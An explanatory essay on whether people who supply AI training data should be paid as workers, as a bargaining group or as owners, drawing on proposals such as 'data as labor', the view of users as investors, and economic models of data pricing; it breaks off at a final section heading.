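# Training data as labour or as capital: who would share in AI rents

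## How training data is supplied and what labour, capital and rent mean

Companies train AI models on very large collections of human-made material, including books, news articles, photographs, recordings, computer code, search histories, and judgements about which of two answers is better. Most people who supply this material receive no money for it. As income from AI has grown, economists and campaigners have asked whether those people should get a share, and on what basis. Some would treat supplying data as work, for which the buyer owes a wage. Others would treat data as an asset, which earns a return for its owner. The distinction affects payment because a worker is typically paid once for work done, while an owner is paid for as long as the asset earns income.

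### Who supplies the data

The term *data contributor* covers anyone whose writing, images, behaviour, recordings or judgements go into training a model. There are roughly four kinds.

Authors sell their books, articles, pictures and code or post them on the open web, and developers copy them, mostly without asking. Most authors get nothing. The largest exception so far is a lawsuit settlement in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay about $3,000 a book for some 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The money compensates authors and publishers for pirated copies, because the judge had found the training itself lawful. The official claimants' site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November 2026.

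People supply data to platforms by using them. They leave search logs, ratings and corrected translations, and they label images when they solve a reCAPTCHA puzzle to show a website that they are human. In return they get a free service but, with few exceptions, no money.

People hired to write, label or grade data do earn money, by the hour or by the task. The work runs from tagging pictures on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to writing model answers in law or medicine. On 5 December 2026 the median advertised rate was $50 an hour on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that gathers openings from dozens of platforms. At the top end, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). (These are advertised rates, and the job board earns referral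 fees, so they are a poor guide to what workers take home.)

So far, employers that record their employees at work seem to pay them only their ordinary wage. Drivers who deliver for Amazon through contractors must sign camera consent forms to get the job, and the recordings of their driving help to build 3D maps. This is a second, "entirely unpaid job", in the words of an essay published by the Social Science Research Council. Office workers are starting to be recorded too. In 2026 Meta logged its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements so that models could learn to use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Staff could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, and some feared that the data would help to build their replacements. Meta suspended it after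 an engineer found that people across the company could read the collected data.

The kinds overlap (a novelist also uses search engines), and many contributors don't know that they are contributing. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, use "data labor" for all of it, paid or unpaid, and define it as activities "that produce digital records useful for capital generation". This definition depends on how the record can be used rather than on the person's intention, so someone whose phone reports its location to a navigation company is performing data labour too. Philosophers and lawyers dispute whether everything covered by such a broad definition is truly work. But Li and colleagues point out that, whether or not it is work, people who don't know that a firm is capturing their data can't withhold it, and so can't bargain over it.

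### Wage, return, rent and marginal value

Four terms from economics run through the debate, and a village bakery is enough to explain them.

Three bakers work there for $100 a day each. That is a *wage*, payment for a person's time and effort, and it stops when the person stops. After the bills for flour and fuel the bakery takes in $600 a day, which leaves $300 for the woman who owns the oven. Part of her $300 is a *return on capital*, the income an owner draws from a lasting asset that helps to produce something else. Suppose she could get $120 a day by leasing the oven to the next village. Then she needs at least $120 to leave it where it is, and the other $180 is *rent* in the economist's sense: income above what it takes to keep an input in use. (A tenant's monthly payment is a different thing with the same name.)

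*Marginal value* is what the whole would lose if one part were removed and everything else stayed the same. If one baker stays at home and the day's takings drop from $600 to $480, that baker's marginal value is $120. The owner can pay the baker only $100 if hers is the only bakery for miles. Economists call a market with one or few buyers, who can hold the price down, a *monopsony*.

The three marginal values add up to $360, less than the $600. So even an owner who paid each baker exactly what that baker adds would have $240 left over, and marginal value alone doesn't determine who deserves it.

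*AI rents* are income from AI above what it takes to keep the owners of each input (chips, engineering talent, investors' money, data) supplying it. Measuring them requires company accounts. A contributor's *marginal value* is the value a model would lose if the developer removed only that person's data. For one blogger among millions this is presumably close to zero, but without any writers there would be no language model. Much of the disagreement over what contributors deserve comes from considering only one of these facts.

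### Why data fits neither box

Suppose one of the bakers writes down a recipe. Writing it takes effort, as other work does, but the written recipe lasts, and the next village can bake from a copy without taking anything away from the first. Economists call such a thing *nonrival* because many people can use it at once without using it up. A loaf is rival, and so is an oven, which can stand in only one kitchen.

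Like a recipe, data can be used repeatedly without being used up. An hourly wage suits labour that the buyer uses up as it is performed, so a baker must work again tomorrow to be paid again. A journalist's article can help train this year's model, next year's and a competitor's with no further work from the journalist, and a single payment for the hours spent writing doesn't account for that reuse. Treating data as capital raises different problems. The owner of an oven can charge for it because nobody can use it without getting into her kitchen, whereas the owner of a text needs copyright, secrecy or a paywall to keep others out. People also usually build ovens on purpose, while much data is a by-product of something a person wanted to do anyway, such as looking up a bus timetable.

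If someone would have made a search without being paid, any payment for the record of it is rent by the definition above. One can still think that person should share in the income, but the argument would have to rest on fairness, because the data would have been produced anyway. By contrast, a lawyer who writes model answers at $400 an hour would not produce the data without a fee.

### The 2018 proposal

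The idea of paying people for everyday data goes back at least to 2013, when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued for it in his book *Who Owns the Future?* Lanier objected to the online culture of "free", in which users earn nothing for their data and don't pay directly for services. He granted that this is a kind of barter, but thought barter gives nobody a reason to supply better data and sends more of the proceeds to the few companies that run the largest platforms, which he called "siren servers".

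Five years later Lanier and four co-authors turned this into a short programme for economists. Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, published in 2018, contend that the trouble with the data economy lies in a social habit of treating data as capital, and that habits of this kind can change. Their precedent is a grim one. Slavery, and to a lesser extent feudalism, treated people's work as a possession of the master or lord, and later reforms recognised it as labour with a claim to its own product. They set the two attitudes to data side by side:

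| | Data as capital | Data as labour |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The firms that collect the data | The individuals who generate it |
| Incentives | Reward entrepreneurs for innovating | Reward ordinary people for more and better data |
| Future of work | AI displaces workers, and a universal basic income supports them | AI creates a new class of data jobs |
| Source of self-worth | Leisure and life away from the digital economy | "Digital dignity" from data work |
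| Social contract | Free services in exchange for free data | Institutions strong enough to bargain with platforms |

Two economic complaints underlie the table. The first is about distribution. Firms such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft were worth as much as Walmart or more while employing a tenth to a hundredth as many people, and by an admittedly primitive estimate they paid far less of their income to labour than the usual 60–70%. The second is about productivity. Free data is mostly about consumption, because people who are good at a job expect pay for showing how they do it. Developers therefore relied on low-paid labellers who lacked context, or persuaded users to help for free. Job listings show that, in a change since 2018, developers now pay doctors and lawyers by the hour, but ordinary users have still not been offered pay.

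The authors call their own binary "too simplistic and extreme", because AI also needs computing power, programmers and entrepreneurs, and user data would not exist as data if firms didn't track, record and organise it. Still, they doubt that the contributors' proper share is negligible. They accept that the value of additional data for estimating any one fixed quantity eventually falls steeply, but they argue that machine learning takes on harder tasks as data accumulates, so the overall returns to data may fall only slowly, or even rise. This was a conjecture in 2018, and they said the relevant production functions were still unmeasured.

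### The monopsony claim

Historical accident partly explains why platforms don't already pay users for their data. Early internet companies gave services away, found they could make money from advertising, and left users accustomed to the exchange. The rest of the explanation is monopsony, the buyer's equivalent of monopoly. *Should we treat data as labor?*, a plain-language summary by Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues for Brookings, explains that a monopsonist pays little and buys less than would be best for society as a whole. They think the data market is an extreme case, because a platform does best when users never realise that their data has a price.

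Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues' evidence concerns the *elasticity* of labour supply, the percentage change in work offered when pay rises by one per cent. The lower it is, the less work a buyer loses by underpaying. They cite an early version of Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, which combined a large set of task listings from Mechanical Turk with five experiments that randomised pay. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, so a task offering 10% more attracts only about 1% more work. In the textbook model, a buyer facing elasticity *e* makes the most profit by paying a fraction *e*/(1+*e*) of the value the last worker adds. At 0.1 that is one eleventh, or about nine cents for each dollar of value. Few buyers probably pay that little, though the model implies they could. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues reason that if small buyers on an open marketplace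 have this much power, a giant platform must have more.

The Microsoft evidence is meant to support that last step. Microsoft runs a large programme that gives people loyalty points for searching with Bing, its search engine. The paper reports even smaller elasticities among the programme's active members than on Mechanical Turk, but only in one sentence, as work in progress, with no figure or method. Another possible explanation is that people search when they need to know something, and a few more points don't give them more questions. The estimate also leaves out anyone whom better rewards might have drawn in, since it covers only active members.

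Low elasticities also weaken the case for the proposal. If pay hardly changes how much data people supply, higher pay would mostly move money from platforms to users, and the promised increase in data would be small. Higher pay could still improve data quality, which the elasticities don't measure. So the monopsony evidence, if it holds up, supports the complaint about distribution more than the one about productivity.

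AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists advertised rates from late 2026 for US residents in law, medicine and finance, which range from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. That spread is consistent with a market where workers don't easily move to the best payer, although a category that broad surely mixes quite different jobs.

"Should We Treat Data as Labor?" argues that countering the power of data buyers will take a combination of competition from firms that depend less on free data, a union of data workers that could call a strike, and regulation. Two of its authors, Lanier and Weyl, were at Microsoft, which the paper names as a company that might gain if users came to see themselves as producers. This is no reason to dismiss the argument, but it is relevant to the paper's choice of Facebook and Google as the main offenders.

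### Three ways of paying

Proposals to pay contributors differ in the capacity in which people would collect.

If people who supply data were treated as individual workers, each would receive a wage or fee. Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner propose this in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. Under their proposal, liking a photo or talking to a voice assistant would become what MIT Technology Review called "the output of a job of sorts".

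*As a bargaining group*, data suppliers would negotiate together, on the reasoning that one person's data is too easy to do without. Noema's *Data As Labor* reports a version in which data cooperatives, which pool their members' data, do the bargaining. A data union that can threaten to withhold data, or a single licence covering many rights holders, would work on the same principle.

*As owners*, contributors would have a claim on income from the data or the models, through a property right in their own data, a share of a model's profits, or a dividend paid to the whole public.

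The phrase "data as capital" is ambiguous. In the 2018 paper it refers to the present arrangement, in which firms own the data and keep the return, and the paper argues against it. Other reformers use the language of assets for the opposite arrangement, in which contributors own the data and receive the return. The 2018 table adds to the confusion by listing individual ownership under labour. A 2020 essay in Phenomenal World distinguishes two reforms, one giving people a property right over data about themselves and the other treating data as their own labour, and rejects both in favour of collective democratic control. The essay notes that under the property version, a person could sell either the use of the data or full ownership of it. If contributors sold ownership, perhaps for very little, firms would own the data again, as they do now.

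## Arguments over whether supplying data is work or ownership

Firms that collect data argue that it is their property because they create it by offering a service that people choose to use, according to *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Are Data Subjects Investors?*, compare this reasoning with an 1871 American case in which a court awarded some horse manure to the man who had gathered it. The horses' owners had abandoned it, and his effort had made it worth something. By the same reasoning, users have no claim to their search logs. Reformers who want to pay users reject the comparison, but they disagree about whether users are more like workers or investors.

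### The case for calling it work

Posner and Weyl, in *Radical Markets*, compare supplying data with "women's work", which people took for granted although everyone depended on it. Their argument is roughly that housework had value but went unpaid out of habit. Users' data has value too, so the lack of payment doesn't show that supplying it isn't work. The law also helped keep housework unpaid. According to *In the Middle of Things*, a paper on the political economy of labour, legal classification played a critical role in producing both waged labour and "valueless care". Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar accusation against platforms, saying they disguise users' labour as casual activity or consumption.

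This answers one objection, but it doesn't establish that supplying data is work. Economists count an activity as household production if, roughly, you could pay someone else to do it for you, as you can with housework. Solving a reCAPTCHA puzzle meets this test, since firms pay people to label images. Looking up a bus timetable doesn't, at least as a source of data, because nobody else can want to know when your bus leaves on your behalf.

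Most user data doesn't fit the everyday idea of work either. People let work take priority over other things, and they think effort deserves pay. A nurse can miss a family dinner because of a shift, but someone who missed it because they were supplying search logs would get little sympathy. (Effort can't be a strict requirement, though. An artist's model earns a fee for sitting still.)

A better argument for calling data supply labour rests on why the law protects workers, rather than on what supplying data feels like. Nearly everyone has to sell their work to get a steady income. An employer can usually manage without one worker more easily than the worker can manage without the job. And because no contract lists every task in advance, the employer keeps a wide power to give orders. These conditions expose workers to bad terms, which minimum wages and unions exist to correct. Data suppliers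 are in a similar position. Nearly everyone who uses the internet gives up data, no single user's departure hurts a platform, and the platform keeps the data for uses nobody has thought of yet. So the law should strengthen suppliers' bargaining position too, whether or not scrolling is a job in the everyday sense.

One reply is that users are more like shareholders, who also don't know what managers are doing with their contribution. Defenders of the labour view answer that shareholders don't know because they have handed the business over to managers, whereas a platform could tell users about each new use of their data and ask permission while remaining a platform. They argue that platforms don't do this because users are too weak to insist. Defenders also doubt that breaking up the big platforms would help much, because a smaller platform could do without any one user just as easily.

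The argument's weakest step seems to be its comparison between needing a wage and using the internet. Someone who quits a job may not be able to pay the rent, while someone who quits a social network loses a free service. Tenants and farmers who sell to a single processor also have weak bargaining power, and the law helps them with rent rules and cooperatives without calling them employees. The argument therefore supports collective bargaining over data better than it supports a wage.

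In their 2026 paper *Are We Horses?*, Kim and Vincent return to the comparison between user data and manure. (Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, also co-wrote the 2020 paper on investors.) They suggest that scrolling, clicking and solving reCAPTCHAs can function as "a thin form of labor". The key issue for them is whether the platform's terms are fair, not who owns the data. They draw on the law of unconscionable contracts, which lets courts refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms. That law also protects borrowers and shoppers, so their case about fairness could probably be made without calling users' activity labour. They expect data unions, data strikes and rights to move or erase data to give users only modest bargaining power. Miller's announcement for the university, *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, quotes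 Kim in bolder terms, saying users can choose to be horses or "the essential workers who build the intelligence of the future".

### The case for calling users investors

Kim's earlier paper defines an investor as anyone who is justified in receiving a financial security from a firm in exchange for a resource. A *financial security* here is a bundle of rights against the firm, which can include rights to be paid, to have a say, to get information and to sell the claim. A person can be an investor without knowing it, much as courts decide whether someone is an employee mostly from objective facts rather than from what that person believes.

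The main argument comes from bookkeeping. A firm's assets must equal its liabilities plus its equity. If an investor puts in $1 million, the firm's assets rise by that amount, and it records either a debt to the investor or a shareholding on the other side of the balance sheet. Data is also an asset, because it will bring in money later. So when a user supplies data, the firm's liabilities or equity must also rise, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the firm owes the user a security.

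On one view, the kind of financial security users should get for their data depends on the kind of data. A name and address are like a bank deposit. The customer can withdraw them by having the firm delete them, and meanwhile earns "interest" in the form of access to the service. For data that needn't identify anyone, such as the fact that somebody in Palo Alto ordered a certain book at 7pm, users get something more like a share. Suppose a firm has an algorithm worth $900 and receives anonymous data worth $100. Training on the data raises the firm's assets by $250, and the services it owes to users cost $50. The data makes up a tenth of the combined $1,000, so the users get a tenth of the remaining $200, or $20, on top of a claim to the $100 of data.

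But the books would also balance if the firm credited the whole value of the data to its existing shareholders. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say their case depends on users keeping some property in the data after handing it over, as a customer who pays for a $2 coffee with a $20 bill keeps a claim to $18 in change. As evidence, they point to the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Californians' right to stop a firm from selling their data, and privacy policies, which don't give platforms exclusive rights. They compare the user to a patient, who lets a surgeon touch her body without giving up her rights to it.

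A right to erase data or forbid its sale gives people control over the data but doesn't entitle them to income from it. The laws that grant these rights also protect only personal data. The GDPR stops applying once data is truly anonymous, and anonymous data is the kind for which Kim and colleagues want users to hold equity. Their legal evidence is therefore fairly good evidence for treating data as a deposit, but poor evidence for giving users a share of the profits.

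They also anticipate the objection that coffee shop customers hand over an asset too, their money, and nobody calls them investors. They answer that the law requires firms to tell users what data they hold and how they use it, as it requires listed companies to inform shareholders, whereas a café doesn't have to tell customers how it spends their money. This seems right, but a duty to inform users is very different from a duty to pay them.

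They think tracking millions of tiny claims would be no harder than running an airline miles scheme. They are more worried about anonymity. To pay someone who searched on a public computer, a firm would first have to identify that person, and so would collect more data.

### People who supplied nothing

Under all these arguments, the claim belongs to the person who supplied the data. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that this leaves out most of what makes data valuable and much of what makes it dangerous. Companies want data about one person largely because it helps them predict or change the behaviour of other people who share some feature with that person.

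Viljoen gives the example of Adam, who regrets his time in a gang. He uploads photos of his tattoos to a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website, trains a recognition system on the photos and sells it to the police, who use it to detain Ben, a man with the same tattoo. Adam agreed to everything, and we can suppose he was paid well, but Ben was never a party to the deal, and no wage or property right for Adam would protect Ben. Outsiders also don't all face the same risk. When a homeowner installs a video doorbell linked to the local police, her neighbours all come under watch, but a Black neighbour faces a greater risk of violence as a result than a white one.

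Viljoen shows that paying suppliers isn't enough. This doesn't make paying them wrong, and Viljoen accepts that people who help create a valuable resource and get nothing for it have a complaint of injustice. The tattoo case also fits surveillance better than language models, since a novelist's chapter reveals nothing about other novelists. But the chapter can help a model write books that compete with theirs. A novelist who licenses cheaply may then hurt novelists who never signed anything, who are in that respect in Ben's position.

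Viljoen proposes democratic control over the data that firms and governments collect and the purposes they collect it for. The Phenomenal World essay offers the US Census as one model, because strict rules limit what the Census Bureau may do with people's answers. On this view, giving the people affected a say matters more than whether the law classifies data as property or labour.

### Objections to any price

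A market in personal data could also damage privacy. Phenomenal World describes how the US immigration agency ICE bought access to a database of the locations of millions of phones, gathered through weather and game apps, and used it to find suspected undocumented immigrants. ICE might have needed a warrant to demand such records from phone carriers, but it avoided the question by buying them like any other customer. Paying the phones' owners would have made this trade look more legitimate without protecting anyone. Payment would also encourage people to share more, and those short of money would find it hardest to refuse. Sellers would probably charge too little, because the risk grows after the sale. People who tagged their friends in photos in 2009 couldn't have known that police contractors would be using such pictures for facial recognition in 2018.

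This is a serious objection to paying people for their location records or medical histories. But the apps' users were paid nothing and ICE got their data anyway, so banning people from selling their data would not have helped them unless the ban also stopped firms from collecting it for free. The objection barely applies to a published novel or a lawyer's model answer about contract law, because neither contains anything private.

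The usual objection to charging for the use of published material as training data is that knowledge is a commons. Data is nonrival, every writer has learned from other writers without paying them, and a price would shut out university researchers and small developers who could have used the text without depriving anyone else of it. This is a good argument about texts that already exist, but it is weaker for future work, such as that of a reporter whose next article depends on income from the last one. Free access to the texts also doesn't guarantee free access to the model, since a firm can train on the commons and then charge the public that contributed to it. Someone who believes in the commons can consistently oppose licence fees for training and still hold that the public should get part of the income from the model.

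### What changes in law

The practical difference between these views lies in the legal rights that go with each status. In simplified form, and for the United States:

| | Employee | Independent contractor | Author with copyright | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | Yes | No | No | No |
| Organising | Law protects unions and strikes | No such protection | No such protection | Votes at company meetings |
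| Sale of the claim | Cannot sell the job | Can usually sell the right to fees already owed | Can sell or license the right | Can usually sell the shares |
| After death | Heirs get unpaid wages only | Heirs get unpaid fees only | Heirs keep the right, usually for 70 years | Heirs keep the shares |
| Tax | Ordinary rates, plus payroll tax shared with the employer | Ordinary rates, plus both halves of that tax | Ordinary rates for the author, even on a sale (songs are an exception) | Lower rates on most dividends and long-term gains |

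Calling data suppliers "workers" wouldn't by itself entitle them to a minimum wage, because contractors are workers too and generally aren't entitled to one. Platforms class most online labellers as contractors, and contractors who agree on prices together can run into antitrust law. A minimum wage would also do little for ordinary users. Someone who spends 20 seconds a day typing searches puts in about two hours a year and would earn about $30 at $15 an hour, however much the searches are worth to the company.

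Ownership lets contributors sell their data, bequeath it and keep earning from it, but it lacks the minimum pay that labour protections can provide. Because ownership rights can be sold, platforms can also ask for them in their terms of service.

Tax advisers already know how to reclassify income from labour as income from capital. Viljoen notes that partners in some firms contribute their work and take their pay as dividends, which are taxed less than a salary for the same work. Data contributors couldn't count on the same advantage, because an author who sells the copyright in her own book generally pays ordinary rates. To get the lower rate, contributors would need shares in a model company rather than ownership of their own text.

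### Where a mixed status makes sense

The same person can be a worker and an owner at different times. An actor earns a fee for the days on set and, under union contracts, *residuals* when the film is shown again. Residuals can pass to the actor's heirs. Employee stock options, which Kim and colleagues mention, are another hybrid. Staff earn them by working, often can't sell them, and gain only if the company does well. A doctor who writes model answers could be paid in either way without contradiction, because the doctor was hired to do a job and the answers remain useful after it ends.

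The same goes for employees whose skills a firm records to train a model, though here it matters a good deal whether the ownership part is held individually or collectively. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, find that individual ownership removes workers' reason to hide what they know. But each worker who sells strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the rest, and all may end up worse off. Collective ownership avoids this and gives the best outcome in their analysis, although workers preferred individual ownership.

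Treating data as both work and property makes much less sense for searches and location trails. Users aren't doing a job that a firm could pay a fee for, and one person's record is worth almost nothing until a firm combines it with millions of others. If users have a claim here, it seems it would have to be collective.

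## Economic models of what one person's data will fetch

A market that deals with people one at a time will probably pay them very little for their data. Economists have modelled several reasons for this, which call for different remedies.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a million people contribute equally to an AI model worth $1 billion. The model's value with *n* contributors is V(*n*) = A·*n*^0.1, where A is a constant. Because the exponent is small, ten times as many contributors would make the model worth only 26% more, and losing nine contributors out of ten would reduce its value by 21%.

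Suppose a model trained on one million people's data is worth $1 billion and would lose about $100 in value if one person left. A developer that pays each contributor this marginal value spends $100 million and keeps $900 million, whereas an equal split of all the value would give each person $1,000. A data union changes the calculation because the developer has to consider losing many people at once. The union might, for example, get half of what its withdrawal would cost the developer.

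| Arrangement | Each person gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at marginal value | $100 | $100m |
| Union with 10% of contributors | $52 | $5.2m |
| Union with 50% | $67 | $33m |
| Union with 90% | $114 | $103m |
| Union with everyone | $500 | $500m |
| 10% equity stake, shared equally | $100 | $100m |
| Equal split of all value | $1,000 | $1bn |

The small union gets less than $100 a head only because it settles for half the developer's loss. One person bargaining alone on the same terms would get $50, so organising a tenth of the contributors raises pay by about 5%. Most of the gain comes only when the union includes nearly all contributors, because a developer facing a union of 90% can still build a model worth $794 million from everybody else's data.

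It can also tempt members to leave. If the 90% withdrew, so few contributors would remain that each one's marginal value would jump to nearly $800, and the developer could offer strikebreakers far more than the $114 members hoped for. A rule extending one agreement to every contributor would remove the temptation.

These results depend heavily on the exponent. Total pay at marginal value always equals the exponent times the model's value, so each person would get $30 at an exponent of 0.03 and $500 at 0.5. A higher exponent also makes the size of a union matter less. At 0.5, a union of 10% would get $257 a member, more than half of what a complete union gets. The formula is least believable when few contributors remain, because taken literally it implies that a model trained on one person's data is worth $251 million. If a real model became useless well before 90% of its contributors had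 left, large unions would do better than the table suggests.

The union's figures also assume that withdrawal works. If the developer already has copies and the law lets it train on them, members can withhold only data they haven't yet produced.

The equity stake initially pays the same as marginal value only because both are set at 10%. After that they differ. If the model's value rises fivefold, the stake is worth $500 a person, and if it falls by four fifths, the stake is worth $20. Someone who took a $100 fee has $100 in either case. The stake would gain even if the whole rise came from better chips, and contributors would need either a law or some bargaining power to get it.

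The formula also leaves out computing power. Suppose computing power and staff cost $700 million of the billion. An equal split of the rest would give $300 each, and a complete union that got half of it would bring in $150 a member rather than $500. Computing power also affects what data adds. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) describes an estimate by Google DeepMind researchers that splits a language model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. One part shrinks as the model gets bigger, with an exponent of 0.34, and the other shrinks as the data grows, with an exponent of 0.28. Ten times the data would cut the second part nearly in half and leave the first unchanged. These exponents describe errors in predicting text, so they can't replace the 0.1 in a formula about dollars. Kasy also argues that developers have used up most of the available text.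 If so, anyone who can still supply more is in a better position than a flat curve implies.

### Selling the same data to many firms

The example has only one buyer, but data is nonrival, so a contributor could sell the same data to several developers. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, ask who should own data when this is possible. The firms in their model resemble makers of self-driving cars. Every mile a customer drives produces data as a by-product, and data makes the firm's workers more productive. A firm learns from its own customers, and from other firms' customers if it can get their data. People dislike firms using their data, and firms fear that selling data will help a rival replace them.

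In the model, firms that own their customers' data use all of it, which is more than the customers would like, and may sell little to other firms. Consumers who own their data don't have to worry about helping a competitor, so they sell it to many firms and hold back only what they value keeping private. Consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome under a wide range of assumptions. Banning data sales protects privacy, but each firm then learns only from its own customers, and the whole economy grows more slowly.

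Ownership matters in Jones and Tonetti's model only because they assume that consumers can't promise to sell to just one firm. If consumers could, a firm would pay them for exclusive access, and the hoarding would return whoever owned the data at first. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a law against exclusive contracts could have the same effect as this assumption. For AI training, this makes the case for non-exclusive licences at least as strong as the case for giving contributors ownership.

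Consumers in this model still sell less data than would be best, because firms' markups on their goods push down its price. With a markup of a third over cost, for instance, consumers would share about 87% of the best amount with other firms. Jones and Tonetti think the exponent on data is probably between 0.03 and 0.10. Under their formulas, with the same markup, consumers' income from data would then be roughly 2% to 8% of what they spend.

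Even that income is offset by higher prices, because firms raise the price of each purchase by the amount of data income it earns the customer. Consumers are better off because firms with more data produce more per worker. The model also has a single typical household, which supplies the data, does the work and owns the firms, so it can't show money moving from shareholders to contributors. It is good support for spreading data widely, but it gives very little guidance on how to share AI rents.

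### When other people's data lowers the price of yours

Jones and Tonetti leave out what one person's data reveals about another. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, centre their model on this data externality. A platform wants to predict something about each of its users and will pay for data that reduces its errors. It makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and she sells if the payment covers the value she places on the privacy she would lose by selling.

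Suppose two users care equally about privacy, and each would want $30 for her data if the other didn't sell. If their characteristics have a correlation of 0.9, the formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive gives a price of about $13 each when both sell. The price falls because the platform can infer much about each user from the other's data, so she gives up less privacy by selling her own. The platform pays under $27 for both users' data, less than the $30 it would have paid for one user's. More generally, a user's price never rises when more people share.

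Competition between platforms doesn't solve this and can make it worse, so splitting up a large platform may do little to raise the price. Low prices aren't always inefficient, though. If everyone values privacy less than the platform values the data, everyone should sell, and the externality only changes who gets the gain. The serious losses arise when people who care a lot about privacy resemble people who don't.

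Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that would remove from each person's data whatever it reveals about others before passing it on. This might work for a platform that predicts shopping habits, but it would probably ruin the data for a language model, which learns mostly from patterns that many people share.

Part of the reasoning also applies to a thriller writer, although she has no privacy at stake in her published books. If a model trained on other people's thrillers can already write passable ones, she may lose readers whether or not she licenses her own. Refusing then protects very little, so she might as well accept a small fee.

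*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) applies a similar idea to a very large market. One intermediary buys data about shopping preferences from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. Consumers also see the data, much as they see recommendations, and it helps them work out what they want. Because everybody else has already agreed to sell, the intermediary has to pay each consumer only for the harm that her own data does her, and not for the harm that other people's data does her.

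As the number of consumers grows, one more person adds almost nothing to an estimate of average demand, so the payment to each falls towards zero. Total payments stay below a fixed ceiling while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the number of consumers. The total can even fall, so that a large dataset costs less than a small one. Consumers do worse here than in the worked example, where total pay at marginal value stays at a tenth of the model's value however many people join.

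If the intermediary cannot count on everyone agreeing, it could approach consumers one at a time and pay the early ones more, since fewer others have sold. But the upper limit on total pay rises only with the logarithm of the number of consumers, so it less than doubles as that number grows from a thousand to a million.

The result depends on anonymity, which the intermediary prefers because anonymous data costs it less. If it collects data with names attached and people's tastes differ, each person's pay stays above a fixed minimum however many others sell, because the producer wants to know each person's tastes and other people's data can't fully reveal them. The nearest equivalent in AI training would be material that few others can supply, such as a specialist's notes on rare diseases. Ordinary web text is more like the anonymous average.

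### Buyers who can hold the price down

A person's data can fetch little because it adds little to the model, or because the buyer pays less than it adds. Monopsony explains only the second. At the supply elasticity of 0.1 that Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite, the textbook formula implies that a buyer pays one eleventh of marginal value, or about $9 instead of $100 in the worked example. Strong competition among developers could therefore raise pay elevenfold in that example, but contributors would still get only a tenth of the model's value. A strong union could push pay past $100, because the developer would risk losing most of its data at once.

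*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) applies the monopsony argument to people whose work is new, such as writers and artists, and who put in more effort if they earn more. A single AI firm offers each creator a price for effort. The creators then decide how hard to work, and each additional hour is harder for them than the last. The firm buys everything they make and earns more when its model is more accurate. Each piece of work contains the creator's own errors, which effort reduces, and some amount of a trend or bias that many creators share.

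Suppose a creator ignores the trend, so that every hour she works adds the same amount to the model, say $100. Her tenth hour costs her $20, her twentieth costs $40, and so on. Ideally she would work 50 hours, because any further hour would cost her more than the $100 it adds. If the firm offers *p* dollars an hour, she works *p*/2 hours, so the firm makes the most profit by offering $50. She then works 25 hours and earns $1,250, instead of the $5,000 she would earn for 50 hours at $100.

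In a large market made up entirely of creators who follow the trend, effort falls to about 79% of the ideal, compared with 50% for the most original creators. Trend-followers' work overlaps so much that even their ideal level of effort is low, and the firm would gain little by reducing it further. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". The term doesn't mean that the firm pays original creators less per hour than other people. The 50% follows from the cost curve they assume, under which 1% more pay brings 1% more effort. If creators respond as weakly as the workers on Mechanical Turk did, the firm would cut their pay more deeply but lose less of their work.

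The same model gives a reason pay might stay low even as original work becomes scarce. Suppose AI tools make conventional work so easy to produce that one more piece is worth almost nothing to the firm. If the firm can't tell which creators are original, it has to offer everyone the same price. With four conventional creators for every original one, that price can't exceed a fifth of what an original contribution adds. Original creators with better options then leave. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't happen if the firm could vary its price by creator. Developers already pay lawyers more than people who tag pictures, so the argument fits bulk purchases of web text better than hired experts.

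One proposal is a body that bargains for all creators together and divides the money according to what each one adds. It would use a fixed sum plus a price per unit of effort, which lets creators share in the gain without distorting how much they work. In the model behind the proposal, this restores the ideal amount of effort. The model assumes that the body knows what each creator contributes and always acts in the creators' interest, and the scheme is presented as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

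*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a pricing scheme in which sellers arrive one after another and may stop taking part if a developer underpays them. It finds that underpaying brings the developer a short-term gain, but that prices tied to the value of the data serve the developer better over time. This incentive would restrain a developer that needs new work from the same experts every month, but it gives much less protection to someone whose old blog posts the developer has already copied.

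### Sellers who are hard to replace

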